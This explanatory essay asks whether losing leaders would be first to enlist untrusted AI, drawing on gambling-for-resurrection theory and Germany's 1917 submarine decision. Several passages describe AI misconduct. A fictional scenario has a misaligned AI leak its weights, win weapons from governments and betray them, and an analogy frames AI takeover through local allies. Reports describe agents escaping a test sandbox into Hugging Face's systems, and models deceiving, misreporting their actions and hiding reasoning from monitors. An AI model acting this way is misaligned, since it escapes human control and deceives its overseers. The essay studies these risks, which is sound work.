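# Gambling for resurrection: would losing sides be the first to enlist untrusted AI?

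## The claim and the argument behind it

In political science, gambling for resurrection means taking a risk that will probably make things worse for one's side, because only an unlikely success would save one's own position. A president who expects to go to prison if the war is lost may order an offensive that the generals expect to fail. The same reasoning leads to the prediction that the first people to hand real power to an AI system they do not trust will be people who are losing. A government about to fall, or officers whose coup is failing, would accept help from an AI that might turn on them, since they expect to be destroyed anyway. A secure government with the same doubts would wait. The prediction rests on theory and historical analogies, and there is little direct evidence about AI.

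A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. An untrusted AI is one whose user has reason to think it may be misaligned and cannot check whether it is. Because distrust depends on what the user knows, an untrusted AI may turn out to be harmless, and a user may feel sure of a system that is in fact misaligned. Only a leader who doubts the AI and uses it anyway is gambling. A leader who uses a misaligned AI without any doubts is making a mistake, which can do as much harm, but winners can make that mistake too.

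Enlisting an AI system means giving it real power (weapons, networks, money, command) in return for help against human rivals. Letting an AI system run a country's air defences counts as enlisting it, but asking a chatbot to translate intercepted messages does not, because the chatbot gains no power it could use later. An enlisted AI betrays the people who gave it power if it uses that power against them.

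Leaders face ruin when they expect, if the present course continues, to lose office and also life, liberty or everything they value. A prime minister who expects to lose an election and retire safely is losing but does not face ruin. A desperate actor is a leader, regime, armed group or band of plotters facing ruin. Because the definition depends on expectation, it also covers a ruler who could safely surrender but does not believe it. An off-ramp is an arrangement, such as exile or amnesty, that lets a leader survive after ending the fight or giving up power.

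The last term is variance, how widely the possible outcomes of a choice are spread. A certain payment of 50 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing have the same average, but the coin toss has higher variance. A gamble raises variance without necessarily raising the average outcome, and a gamble for resurrection usually lowers the average for everyone except the person making it.

### Why a misaligned AI might need people

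An AI system runs on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off, and it has no soldiers or factories of its own. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes in detail how an AI might get round this. In the story, set in 2027, an American company's misaligned model, Agent-4, expects its makers to shut it down. It could copy itself out of the company's data centre, but it would then have little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if the escape were discovered. So it lets Chinese hackers steal it. After Washington and then Beijing shut it down, it leaks its parameters across the internet and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less.

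More than a dozen governments reject American inspection terms and start using Agent-4, at first for low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 also helps hackers, terrorists and criminals, because governments in trouble will hand over more power to solve their problems. As war comes closer, many of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and cruise missiles. In the scenario's words, "desperate leaders are the most willing to hand over power to Agent-4". Agent-4 and a Chinese partner AI eventually make a private deal with the leading American AI, and the authoritarian governments among their hosts learn too late that the two have betrayed them.

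That comment about desperate leaders is an assumption of the plot, so it isn't evidence for the claim. The governments in the story also mostly fear that a superpower will leave them behind, which is milder than facing ruin. The useful part of the scenario is its account of what an AI would want from people (computers, cover, weapons, political protection) and its suggestion that an AI could help create the desperation it benefits from.

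The historical argument for human partners comes from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, who is also a member of the AI Futures Project, argues that an AI could take over without godlike technology or more strength than the rest of the world combined. His examples are three conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Portuguese, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, against enemies who in several battles had more cannons than he did.

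Local allies made up most of the difference. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage, killed him, and then allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given a few months later, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the newcomer beats one rival at a time and each victory brings in allies for the next fight. He said one could picture an AI takeover in a similar way, with humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than fighting robots. The advised side would win, and the advisers would end up as the real rulers.

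The conquests also ended badly for many of the allies. The Spanish broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake his capital. But one reader of the talk noted that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, kept a favoured status after the conquest.

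The main objection to Kokotajlo's reading is that disease and existing disorder explain much of the conquistadors' success. Matthew Barnett and other readers argued that Old World epidemics broke the American empires, so that Spanish skill and equipment explain much less than the essay claims. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and Pizarro arrived during the civil war that followed. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. However, Afonso wanted ports, and taking a port is a smaller feat than toppling an empire. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his essay is best read as a suggestive comparison.

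Disorder is less of a problem for the claim about desperate actors than for Kokotajlo's general thesis, because regimes face ruin mostly in disordered times. The analogy is weak for a different reason, which readers of the talk also noted: peoples in Mexico and Peru were already hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. That is ordinary balancing, and many of Cortés's allies seem to have joined him because they saw a chance to throw off a hated overlord. Cortés himself came closest to facing ruin, since his expedition was illegal, he had destroyed his own ships, and a Spanish force twice the size of his had landed to arrest him. The conquests therefore support the idea that local factions will ally with a dangerous outsider, and that the outsider can end up ruling them, but they are poor evidence that the factions nearest to destruction do it first.

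### Untrusted AI in 2026

The word "untrusted" already fits real systems. In July 2026 AI agents (models equipped with tools that work through tasks on their own) broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. From 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in a software-package server to reach the internet, and they left each other messages on the same server. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for solutions. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19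 July. It describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls those actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

This was a narrow kind of misalignment, closer to cheating in an exam than to planning to seize power. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. That should reassure an ordinary customer more than someone running a stolen or altered copy without those protections. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but it was a limited check on OpenAI's account because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report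 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, over the model's conduct. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also faulted how it reported to users on its work. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and misreported its own actions in some tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

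The other half of the definition, that the user cannot check, also fits. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, as the most aligned model in the world. The news site Transformer pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, the model is much harder to monitor than earlier ones and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also unusually aware of when it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. The safeguards in OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with the model) include stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full record of work including its reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A besieged government with a copy of such a model would probably have few of these checks. The Hugging Face intrusion and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that capable systems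 can act outside their instructions and that their developer had trouble noticing this or ruling it out, though neither case involved a human faction enlisting an AI.

### The six premises

The argument that losing sides would be the first to enlist untrusted AI, and that something can be done about it, has six steps.

1. Leaders facing ruin accept odds they would otherwise refuse.
2. Enlisting an untrusted AI is a gamble of that kind.
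3. Desperate actors can get AI capable enough to matter.
4. Nobody between the leader and the AI stops it.
5. So the risk sits mainly with losers.
6. So giving losers a way out lowers it.

Premise 1 is about people and does not depend on AI, so past wars are evidence for or against it. Premise 2 applies the idea to AI. It requires both that the AI's help has some real chance of reversing the defeat and that the leader sees the AI might betray them. A leader who thinks the AI cannot help has no reason to enlist it. A leader who thinks it is perfectly safe will enlist it whether winning or losing, so desperation would not explain the decision.

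Premise 3 is about access to AI. A desperate actor would need either a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) or an open-weight model good enough for the purpose. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computers can run and alter it. Premise 4 is about the officers, engineers and officials who would have to connect the system to weapons or networks, any of whom might refuse.

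The first four premises must all hold in the same case. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each premise has an even chance of holding for a desperate actor once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is one in sixteen.

Premise 5 does not follow from the first four. It compares desperate actors with secure ones, but the earlier premises don't establish how secure actors behave. With one chance in sixteen each, ten desperate actors would produce 0.6 enlistments on average. Two secure great powers, each with an even chance of enlisting an untrusted AI out of, say, fear of a rival or overconfidence, would produce one, and they would have far more weapons and money to hand over. So premises 1 to 4 could all be true while most of the danger came from strong actors. To support premise 5, we would need to know how secure actors behave, how many desperate ones there are, and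 how much power each could hand over.

Premise 6 depends more on premise 1 than on premise 5. If fear of ruin drives the gamble, removing that fear should weaken the motive. An off-ramp could do this if the leader believes the offer, even if losing sides made up a small part of the total risk. Premise 5 determines how much of the total risk such offers could remove.

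## Why losing leaders take long-shot risks

The idea that leaders facing ruin accept odds they would otherwise refuse comes from research on why governments keep fighting, and sometimes escalate, wars they know they are losing. Political scientists have built formal models that explain this without assuming that leaders enjoy danger or misjudge their chances. In these models, a leader takes the risk because he wants to stay in office and the people who can remove him judge him by how the war turns out.

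### Voters who can only see the result

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats war as a problem of delegation. Citizens leave decisions about foreign intervention to a head of state who knows much more than they do about the enemy, the army and the chances of success. Afterwards, they cannot tell a foolish decision from a sensible one that failed through bad luck, so they decide whether to keep the leader based on the outcome of the conflict.

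This rule is useful because a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has reason not to start a reckless war. But it sometimes leads voters to dismiss an able leader who made the best decision available, and it stops restraining a leader once the war is going badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president can accept poor peace terms today or order an offensive that has a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of producing a much worse defeat. Voters would want him to accept the terms if they had read the intelligence reports, but they haven't, and they will remove him if he accepts. After a worse defeat, they can still only remove him. Peace gives him no chance of staying in office and the offensive gives him 10%, so he orders the offensive.

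Voters cannot easily fix this rule. If they promised to spare a leader who cut his losses, an adventurous leader would know before starting a war that he could back out without penalty. In Downs and Rocke's analysis, the threat of punishment that deters leaders from starting reckless wars also leads them to prolong failing ones.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that the leader knows more than the people who judge him and that losing office is the worst thing that can happen to him. Both are questionable. In many regimes the people who can remove a ruler are generals who know the military situation as well as he does. And a president who would retire comfortably after a modest defeat, but go to prison after a crushing one, has good reason to settle for the modest defeat.

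### The survival curve

The gamble does not require ignorant voters. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows this with a model in which everybody has full information. Two leaders dispute an outcome between 0 and 1, where 0 is total defeat for one of them and 1 is total victory for him. He cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a group of n people, called the selectorate. These might be the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and party officials in a dictatorship. Each member supports him with probability s, which rises as the outcome improves for him.

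The number of supporters then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. Goemans and Fey approximate it with a bell curve, which gives the leader's chance of survival:

survival = Φ[√n(s − 1/2)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. At s = 1/2 the bracket is zero and the leader has an even chance of surviving. Suppose n = 200, so that √n is about 14.1, and s equals the outcome of the war. At an outcome of 0.4 the bracket is 14.1 × (−0.1) = −1.41, and the leader's chance of survival is Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. At 0.6 the bracket is +1.41 and the chance is about 92%. The leader is practically certain to fall at 0.2 and to survive at 0.8.

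| Outcome expected on average | Choice | Chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (losing) | 0.4 for certain | 8% |
| 0.4 (losing) | Even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 | 46% |
| 0.6 (winning) | 0.6 for certain | 92% |
| 0.6 (winning) | Even bet on 0.4 or 0.8 | 54% |

If the outcome slides from 0.4 to 0.2, the losing leader's chance of survival drops by only 8 percentage points, which is all he had to lose. If it climbs to 0.6, his chance rises by 84 points. The winning leader stands to lose 84 points and gain only 8. The curve of survival against the outcome is nearly flat at the bottom, steep around one half and nearly flat again at the top. The same leader with the same tastes therefore seeks risk when he is losing and avoids it when he is winning. This answers the political scientist James Fearon's objection that leaders who like risk are rare. Goemans and Fey reply that he had in mind leaders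 who like risk whatever their situation, and their model does not need any.

The bets in the table leave the country no worse off on average. Goemans and Fey consider only such bets for simplicity, but they say the same logic applies to bets that lower the average. For example, a leader might have to choose between a certain outcome of 0.4 and a bet with a one-in-ten chance of 0.6 and a nine-in-ten chance of total defeat. The bet is far worse for the country, with an average outcome of 0.06. Yet by their formula, the leader's chance of survival is 9.2% with the bet and 7.9% without it, so he takes it. He would refuse only if the chance of success were below about one in twelve.

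Goemans and Fey also show how to find the best gamble among all those with a given average. For the leader at 0.4, this is roughly a 65% chance of an outcome of 0.61 and a 35% chance of total defeat, which raises his chance of survival to about 62%. He aims for a success just large enough to keep him in office. Since he would lose office anyway if he fails, he accepts the worst possible failure in exchange for better odds of success.

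These percentages show the shape of the curve and are not real odds. The printed formula divides by √n, but the standard deviation of the number of supporters is √(ns(1 − s)), which is at most half as large. The correct figure makes the curve steeper and gambling more attractive. At an outcome of 0.4, the leader's chance of survival drops from 8% to well under 1%, while the even bet gives him about 50%. The formula also leaves out that real supporters watch one another and change sides together. Including this would flatten the curve and weaken the motive to gamble.

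To end the war, the winning side must offer a settlement that gives the losing leader the same chance of survival as his best gamble. In the model, a leader at 0.4 would need a settlement worth about 0.52 to him. The winner would then drop from 0.6 to 0.48, and his own supporters might remove him for it. Goemans and Fey prove that, when the selectorates are large enough, the result depends on whose supporters demand more from the war. If the loser's supporters demand more, the winner would have to concede too much, so he lets the loser gamble. If the loser's supporters demand less, a smaller concession is enough to end the war. Only one side can make offers in this model. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold in a richer model, but they did not work it out. The model also can't account for offers of exile or immunity, because its leaders value only office.

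Goemans and Fey concede that models like theirs are hard to test. A statistical test would require data on what outcome each leader expected and how much he valued each possible outcome. They instead trace a single case, Germany's decision in January 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare, which they say they deliberately chose because the gamble arguably changed history. A case chosen this way can show that the mechanism sometimes operates, but it provides little evidence of how often.

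### What happens to fallen leaders

Leaders who lose power can also face exile, prison or death. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) gathered data on how leaders left power and what happened to them afterwards. He separates regular exits, which follow the country's own rules (such as a lost election or a term limit), from irregular exits, in which somebody uses or threatens force. About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. He attributes this to people who seize power wanting to make sure that the leader they overthrew cannot return.

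The 80% overstates the share of leaders who were killed or imprisoned, because these figures count exile as a punishment. A ruler who expects to be executed would see exile as a way out. The figures also show what happened to leaders, while the theory is about what they expected. Still, the gap is so wide that a leader who sees a coup coming has good reason to fear punishment as well as the loss of his job.

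Goemans argues that defeat makes a coup more likely. The public takes defeat as a sign of incompetence. Officers who performed badly expect to lose their careers when the government reorganises the army, and a coup may save them, so they too can gamble for resurrection. The enemy may also demand limits on the armed forces, which gives the army a reason to seize power and overturn the peace. Victory makes a coup less likely, because it raises the army's standing and makes it harder for plotters to win over the troops. In his results, international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of a regular exit but significantly changes the risk of an irregular one, such as a coup. If that is right, fighting a war to stay in power makes sense mainly for leaders who fear removal by force.

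Punishment encourages gambling only under some conditions, which we can find by adding it to the survival formula. Suppose staying in office is worth 1, safe retirement 0, and prison or death −D. The leader can have 0.4 for certain, or an even bet on 0.2 or 0.6.

- Suppose he can retire safely if he falls at 0.4 or above, but his enemies will kill him if he falls at 0.2. The certain outcome is worth 0.08 to him, and the bet is worth 0.46 − 0.5D. He refuses the bet if D is more than about 0.76. A leader who dreads death as much as he values office therefore accepts the modest defeat.
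- Suppose his enemies will kill him whenever he falls. The certain outcome is now worth 0.08 − 0.92D, and the bet is worth 0.46 − 0.54D. He prefers the bet however large D is.

Fear of punishment restrains a leader if the punishment gets worse with the size of the defeat, but it pushes him to gamble if even a modest defeat brings the full penalty. Threatening to hang a leader for what he does next therefore won't lower the risk of a gamble if he already expects to hang.

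Goemans applied this reasoning to different kinds of regime in his earlier book *War and Punishment* (2000), which asks why the First World War lasted so long. A democratic leader who loses a war modestly will probably lose office but keep his life and liberty. A dictator with a strong police force can often survive a modest defeat by repressing the opposition. Regimes in between, such as imperial Germany and tsarist Russia, exclude most people from power but can't reliably repress them. Their leaders expected even a modest defeat to bring revolution and severe punishment, so it looked hardly better to them than a total one. Goemans concludes that the fate German and Russian leaders expected after office explains why they continued an effort they knew was failing, while the overall probability of losing office doesn't explain why leaders fought on for four years.

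The First World War alone cannot isolate the effect of regime type, since Germany and Britain differed in many other ways, including their military prospects. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) offers a broader test. In its model, leaders concede more for peace if their tenure depends less on the outcome and if losing office has milder consequences. Debs and Goemans report that the theory correctly predicts which types of non-democratic regime become involved in war. It would also help explain why democracies rarely fight one another, because democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on the result of a war and they fare relatively well after leaving office. The study supports the link between a leader's fate and willingness to compromise, but it only indirectly supports the idea that frightened leaders prefer high-variance methods, because becoming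 involved in a war is different from choosing a long shot during one.

Goemans reports that he and Giacomo Chiozza found in 2004 that victory does not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. Winston Churchill lost an election within months of Germany's surrender, and George H. W. Bush lost one after winning the Gulf War of 1991. If victory doesn't keep leaders in power, gambling for it makes little sense. The theory can still hold, because leaders act on what they believe, and they may believe that victory will save them. Also, a leader who fears a coup may only need a victory that keeps the army loyal, and he doesn't have to worry about voters who turn to economic questions afterward. Even so, the finding counts against any simple claim that leaders win wars to keep power.

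### Other explanations of disastrous decisions

Several explanations besides gambling for resurrection predict that losing leaders will make reckless decisions, so such a decision is not in itself evidence of a gamble for resurrection. These explanations also imply different ways to reduce the behaviour.

Prospect theory offers a psychological explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who proposed it in 1979, found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They asked participants to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain money. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% risk of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. The sums were hypothetical, and the participants' careers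 were not at stake. Goemans and Fey state that their model does not assume a psychological taste for risk.

A losing leader is nearly always facing a loss in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, so prospect theory and gambling for resurrection usually predict the same choice. Their predictions differ when the leader's personal fate changes but the war does not. Suppose a new leader inherits a failing war for which nobody will blame him. If he gambles as readily as his predecessor, prospect theory is the better explanation. If he makes peace instead, his predecessor's fear for himself probably mattered. A believable offer of immunity would be a similar test. It should make a leader more willing to stop if he was gambling for his own survival, but under prospect theory it might change little, because he would still feel the loss of the war. Real cases are rarely this clear, since a new leader often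 takes power because he promised peace.

Diversionary war is harder to separate from gambling for resurrection, and Goemans and Fey describe their own model as one of diversionary war. In the older version of the idea, a leader in trouble at home starts a foreign conflict because an outside threat unites people behind him. The conflict itself helps him, so he should prefer a small, safe one against a weak opponent and stop once his popularity recovers. A leader gambling for resurrection benefits only from success, which is why he accepts a course that will probably fail. The strength of the enemy he chooses and when he stops can therefore help distinguish the two motives.

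Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978, which Goemans describes, shows how a war can help a ruler whether or not he wins it. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president had a suspicious car accident, parts of the army revolted. Amin crushed the revolt, survivors fled across the border, and he sent troops after them. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanian troops had been, and their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and dumped the bodies to look like battle casualties. The invasion gave Amin a way to kill his opponents in the army and let the rest of his soldiers plunder. But Tanzania's army drove him out of Uganda in 1979.

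The statistical evidence for diversionary war is mixed. One study that Goemans cites found no significant link between the popularity of American presidents and their use of force. Another found that British governments behaved more aggressively when support for the prime minister's party was low. Goemans suggests that earlier researchers got inconsistent results because they lumped together leaders who feared an election and leaders who feared a coup.

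A leader may also fight on because he does not trust the enemy to keep a peace agreement, or take a drastic step to show resolve. Goemans and Fey separate distrust of the enemy from fear of one's own people by looking at what the leader demands in negotiations. A government that expects the enemy to break the peace will insist on fortresses and defensible borders, while one that fears revolution will insist on land and money to hand out at home. Goemans and Fey conclude that Germany's demands in late 1916 fitted the second description better, although the same strip of territory could serve both purposes. Germany had also already launched unrestricted submarine warfare twice, so the British would have learned little about its resolve from a third attempt. Offering a leader immunity as an off-ramp may help if he fears his own people, but it will not help if his real worry is that the enemy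 will attack again after he disarms.

Finally, a leader may not know how bad the odds are. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modelled how dictators end up with poor advisers. A competent deputy can better judge when he would gain by betraying the ruler, so a ruler who fears betrayal chooses deputies who are loyal but less able. The more enemies a ruler has jailed or killed, the more he would suffer if he fell, so the more weight he puts on loyalty. He then makes disastrous decisions because nobody around him sees the danger or dares to mention it.

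A ruler in that position is making a mistake, not gambling in the sense defined earlier. Researchers have trouble telling the two apart because a ruler who expects a terrible fate has more reason to take a long shot knowingly, and is also more likely to have surrounded himself with people who cannot tell him that it is one. A statistical link between harsh punishment and disastrous wars would therefore fit either explanation, but records from inside the government can separate them. The leader gambled if he heard a realistic estimate of the odds and went ahead because the alternative was certain ruin, but he was misinformed if the warnings never reached him or he sincerely rejected them. Minutes and letters written before the decision are the best evidence. Memoirs are much weaker, because after a defeat the advisers want to say they gave a warning and the leader wants to say he had no choice.

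## Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

On 9 January 1917 Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a plan to sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning, neutral ships included, from 1 February. His advisers expected it to bring the United States into the war against Germany. Stibbe and Mombauer (2009), in *Germany's 'last card'*, call the decision arguably the turning point of the First World War. It is also unusually well documented. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, reprints the findings of a German parliamentary committee that went through the government's files in 1919 and 1920, along with the memoirs of five men close to the decision. The memoirs should be read with caution because their writers were assigning blame for a lost war. The committee was political too, and one of its seven members protested that the others had mixed facts with judgements.

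### After Verdun

At the start of 1916 General Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German General Staff, told Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg that Germany could not end the war by fighting on land. He still attacked the French at Verdun in February, but he also wanted the navy to use its submarines, or U-boats, without restriction. The laws of war required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked being shelled or rammed. Torpedoing ships without warning was safer for the submarine and more effective, but it killed neutral passengers and brought Germany close to war with the United States.

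In March 1916 Bethmann persuaded the Kaiser to refuse the navy's request for unrestricted submarine warfare. He thought the navy had too few boats. Only 35 were suitable, and only 17 of those would have gone to the waters around Britain. In May, after a U-boat torpedoed the passenger ship Sussex, Germany promised Washington that it would follow the old rules, though it reserved the right to change its mind. Bethmann called unrestricted submarine warfare a "Vabanque-spiel", an all-or-nothing game that staked Germany's existence as a great power.

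Bethmann's refusal was easier to defend while the army seemed to have another way to win. Goemans and Fey quote the diary of a member of the Reichstag, the German parliament. Conservatives asked Bethmann that spring how he would get an acceptable peace without submarines, and he pointed to the offensive at Verdun. When they asked again in the autumn, after it had failed, he had no answer.

At the end of August Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg replaced Falkenhayn, with General Erich Ludendorff as his deputy. Both favoured the submarine campaign but asked to delay it, because Romania had just entered the war against Germany and they had no troops to spare if neutral neighbours did the same. In October the Centre Party, whose votes decided majorities in the Reichstag, announced that it would back whatever the army command decided about submarines. Bethmann could no longer count on parliament's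 support if he opposed the generals.

### The admiral's sums

On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent Hindenburg the case for starting unrestricted submarine warfare at once. Holtzendorff (1916) put the British merchant fleet at about 20 million tons. He subtracted ships serving the armed forces, the coastal trade and Britain's allies, and ships under repair, which left at most 8 million tons to supply the country. From port statistics, he estimated the figure at about 6.75 million. Adding Allied and neutral ships brought his total to about 10.75 million tons.

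He then made two predictions. U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month, a target that went back to a study by Richard Fuss of February 1916, according to *Germany’s submarine campaign 1917*. Fear would also keep at least two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping from sailing to Britain. Over five months the figures work out as follows:

- 5 × 600,000 = 3.0 million tons sunk
- 2/5 × 3 million = 1.2 million tons frightened away
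- 4.2 million ÷ 10.75 million = 39% of the traffic lost

In another translation of the letter, Holtzendorff's *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (1916), traffic falls to 39% of its former level. This does not fit his own numbers, since he estimated that a campaign under the old rules would cut traffic by only 18%.

Bad harvests made the timing urgent. North America would have almost no wheat to spare from February, so Britain would have to fetch grain from Argentina, India and Australia, and the longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff promised that if the campaign began by 1 February, Britain would sue for peace within five months, before the next harvest. He considered war with the United States so serious that Germany should do everything it could to avoid it, but he argued that American entry would make little difference, because too few ships were available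 to bring over large numbers of troops and American money could not replace ships. If Germany missed this opportunity, probably its last, he foresaw only mutual exhaustion.

Holtzendorff asserted in his letter that Britain could not bear to lose 39% of its traffic, but he gave no calculation of how much it could lose before it gave up. Karl Helfferich, the deputy chancellor, objected in a telegram to headquarters on 9 January that nobody could show what percentage would break Britain. He added that the United States, once it was fighting, could cut its own grain consumption by a tenth and free enough to feed Britain for three months. In October he had told a Reichstag committee that Britain could take ships back from military service. The navy's earlier forecasts were another reason for doubt. By Bethmann's account, its leaders had promised in 1915 that Britain would yield within six weeks,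 and in 1916 within six months.

### The decision at Pless

Germany and its allies offered peace talks on 12 December 1916 without naming any conditions, and on 18 December President Woodrow Wilson asked every government to state its terms. The next day David Lloyd George, in his first speech as British prime minister, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". By guarantees he chiefly meant the removal of Prussia's "military caste". Goemans and Fey argue that British leaders knew Germany would refuse. On 28 December the cabinet heard that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine attacks from March, but British leaders were confident of winning in the end and preferred that risk to a settlement that would satisfy Germany.

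Ludendorff told the German Foreign Office in December 1916 that without ruthless submarine warfare Germany would lose the campaign. On 8 January he, Hindenburg and Holtzendorff met at army headquarters in Pless. They agreed to start the submarine warfare on 1 February and to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann resisted. "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions," Hindenburg said. He added that "the situation cannot get any worse," according to the historian Holger Herwig's translation, which is quoted in the notes to Holtzendorff's memorandum.

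Bethmann reached Pless the next morning and learned that the Kaiser already agreed with the generals. In the arguments beforehand, he had asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were mistaken. The Admiralty had answered by asking where he expected to stand in the autumn if Germany had not made proper use of its U-boats and was, "through exhaustion, compelled to beg for peace". At the evening council, which lasted about half an hour, he said that nobody could prove whether the campaign would succeed or fail. He rated American help to the enemy more highly than the generals did, but he had no peace talks to offer instead, so he could not advise the Kaiser to overrule them.

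On 28 January Bethmann received a telegram in which Wilson offered to keep working for peace if Germany told him its terms. Bethmann sent them, but he also heard that the U-boats had sailed and that nobody could recall them. The parliamentary committee doubted that recalling them was impossible, though it thought that by then nobody in Germany had the power to stop the campaign.

### What the submarines achieved

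The U-boats sank roughly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had forecast. The table gives the usual modern estimates of tonnage lost to submarines in all waters, rounded to the nearest 10,000 tons. Other counts differ by several per cent.

| Month in 1917 | Forecast (tons) | Sunk (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 600,000 | 520,000 |
| March | 600,000 | 560,000 |
| April | 600,000 | 860,000 |
| May | 600,000 | 620,000 |
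| June | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| Five months | 3,000,000 | 3,260,000 |
| July | | 560,000 |
| September | | 350,000 |
| November | | 300,000 |

Britain did not sue for peace, because Holtzendorff was wrong about what the sinkings would do. Neutral shipowners were less frightened than he had assumed, so much of the traffic he expected to stop continued. He had also claimed that the British lacked the officials and discipline for rationing, but they managed it. The parliamentary committee blamed the navy above all for underestimating American commercial help and the measures Britain could take against submarines.

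The most important of those measures was the convoy. Britain ordered merchant ships to sail in groups with armed escorts, over the Royal Navy's objections. In the open ocean a group of ships is nearly as hard to find as a single one, and a U-boat that finds it must also face the escorts. Sinkings fell by more than half between June and November.

The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. By then U-boats had sunk several American ships, and newspapers had published a telegram in which the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico. Holtzendorff was right that American troops would be slow to arrive, and they had little effect on the Western Front for another year. But the German planners had considered only whether their own supplies would last until the summer of 1917, and had not worked out what would happen if Britain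 was still fighting then. The expected arrival of the Americans pushed Germany into a great offensive in spring 1918. It used up Germany's best troops, and at the end of September the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

### A gamble or the better plan?

Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign raised the variance of the outcome without improving the average. It offered the only chance of good terms but made a crushing defeat more likely. Some of the men involved described it this way. Helfferich warned that if the campaign failed, Germany would be "lost for centuries". Ludendorff said in early 1917 that he did not expect to bring England to its knees, only to leave it so short of ships that it would accept a "sensible peace".

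Whether the campaign also lowered Germany's average outcome depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers on Goemans and Fey's scale from 0 to 1, that the campaign had a 40% chance of ending at 0.6 and a 60% chance of ending at 0.1, for an average of 0.3. It would then have been riskier but better on average for the country than slow exhaustion ending at 0.2, and both riskier and worse on average than a compromise peace at 0.4, if one was available.

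The parliamentary committee thought Wilson could have brought the two sides to talks, because Britain depended on American credit and the American central bank had just discouraged further lending. Helfferich, who had opposed the submarine plan, thought a tolerable peace was out of reach, because Britain and its allies had demanded terms that only a beaten Germany would accept. The committee has a stronger case that talks could have begun than that they would have produced a peace.

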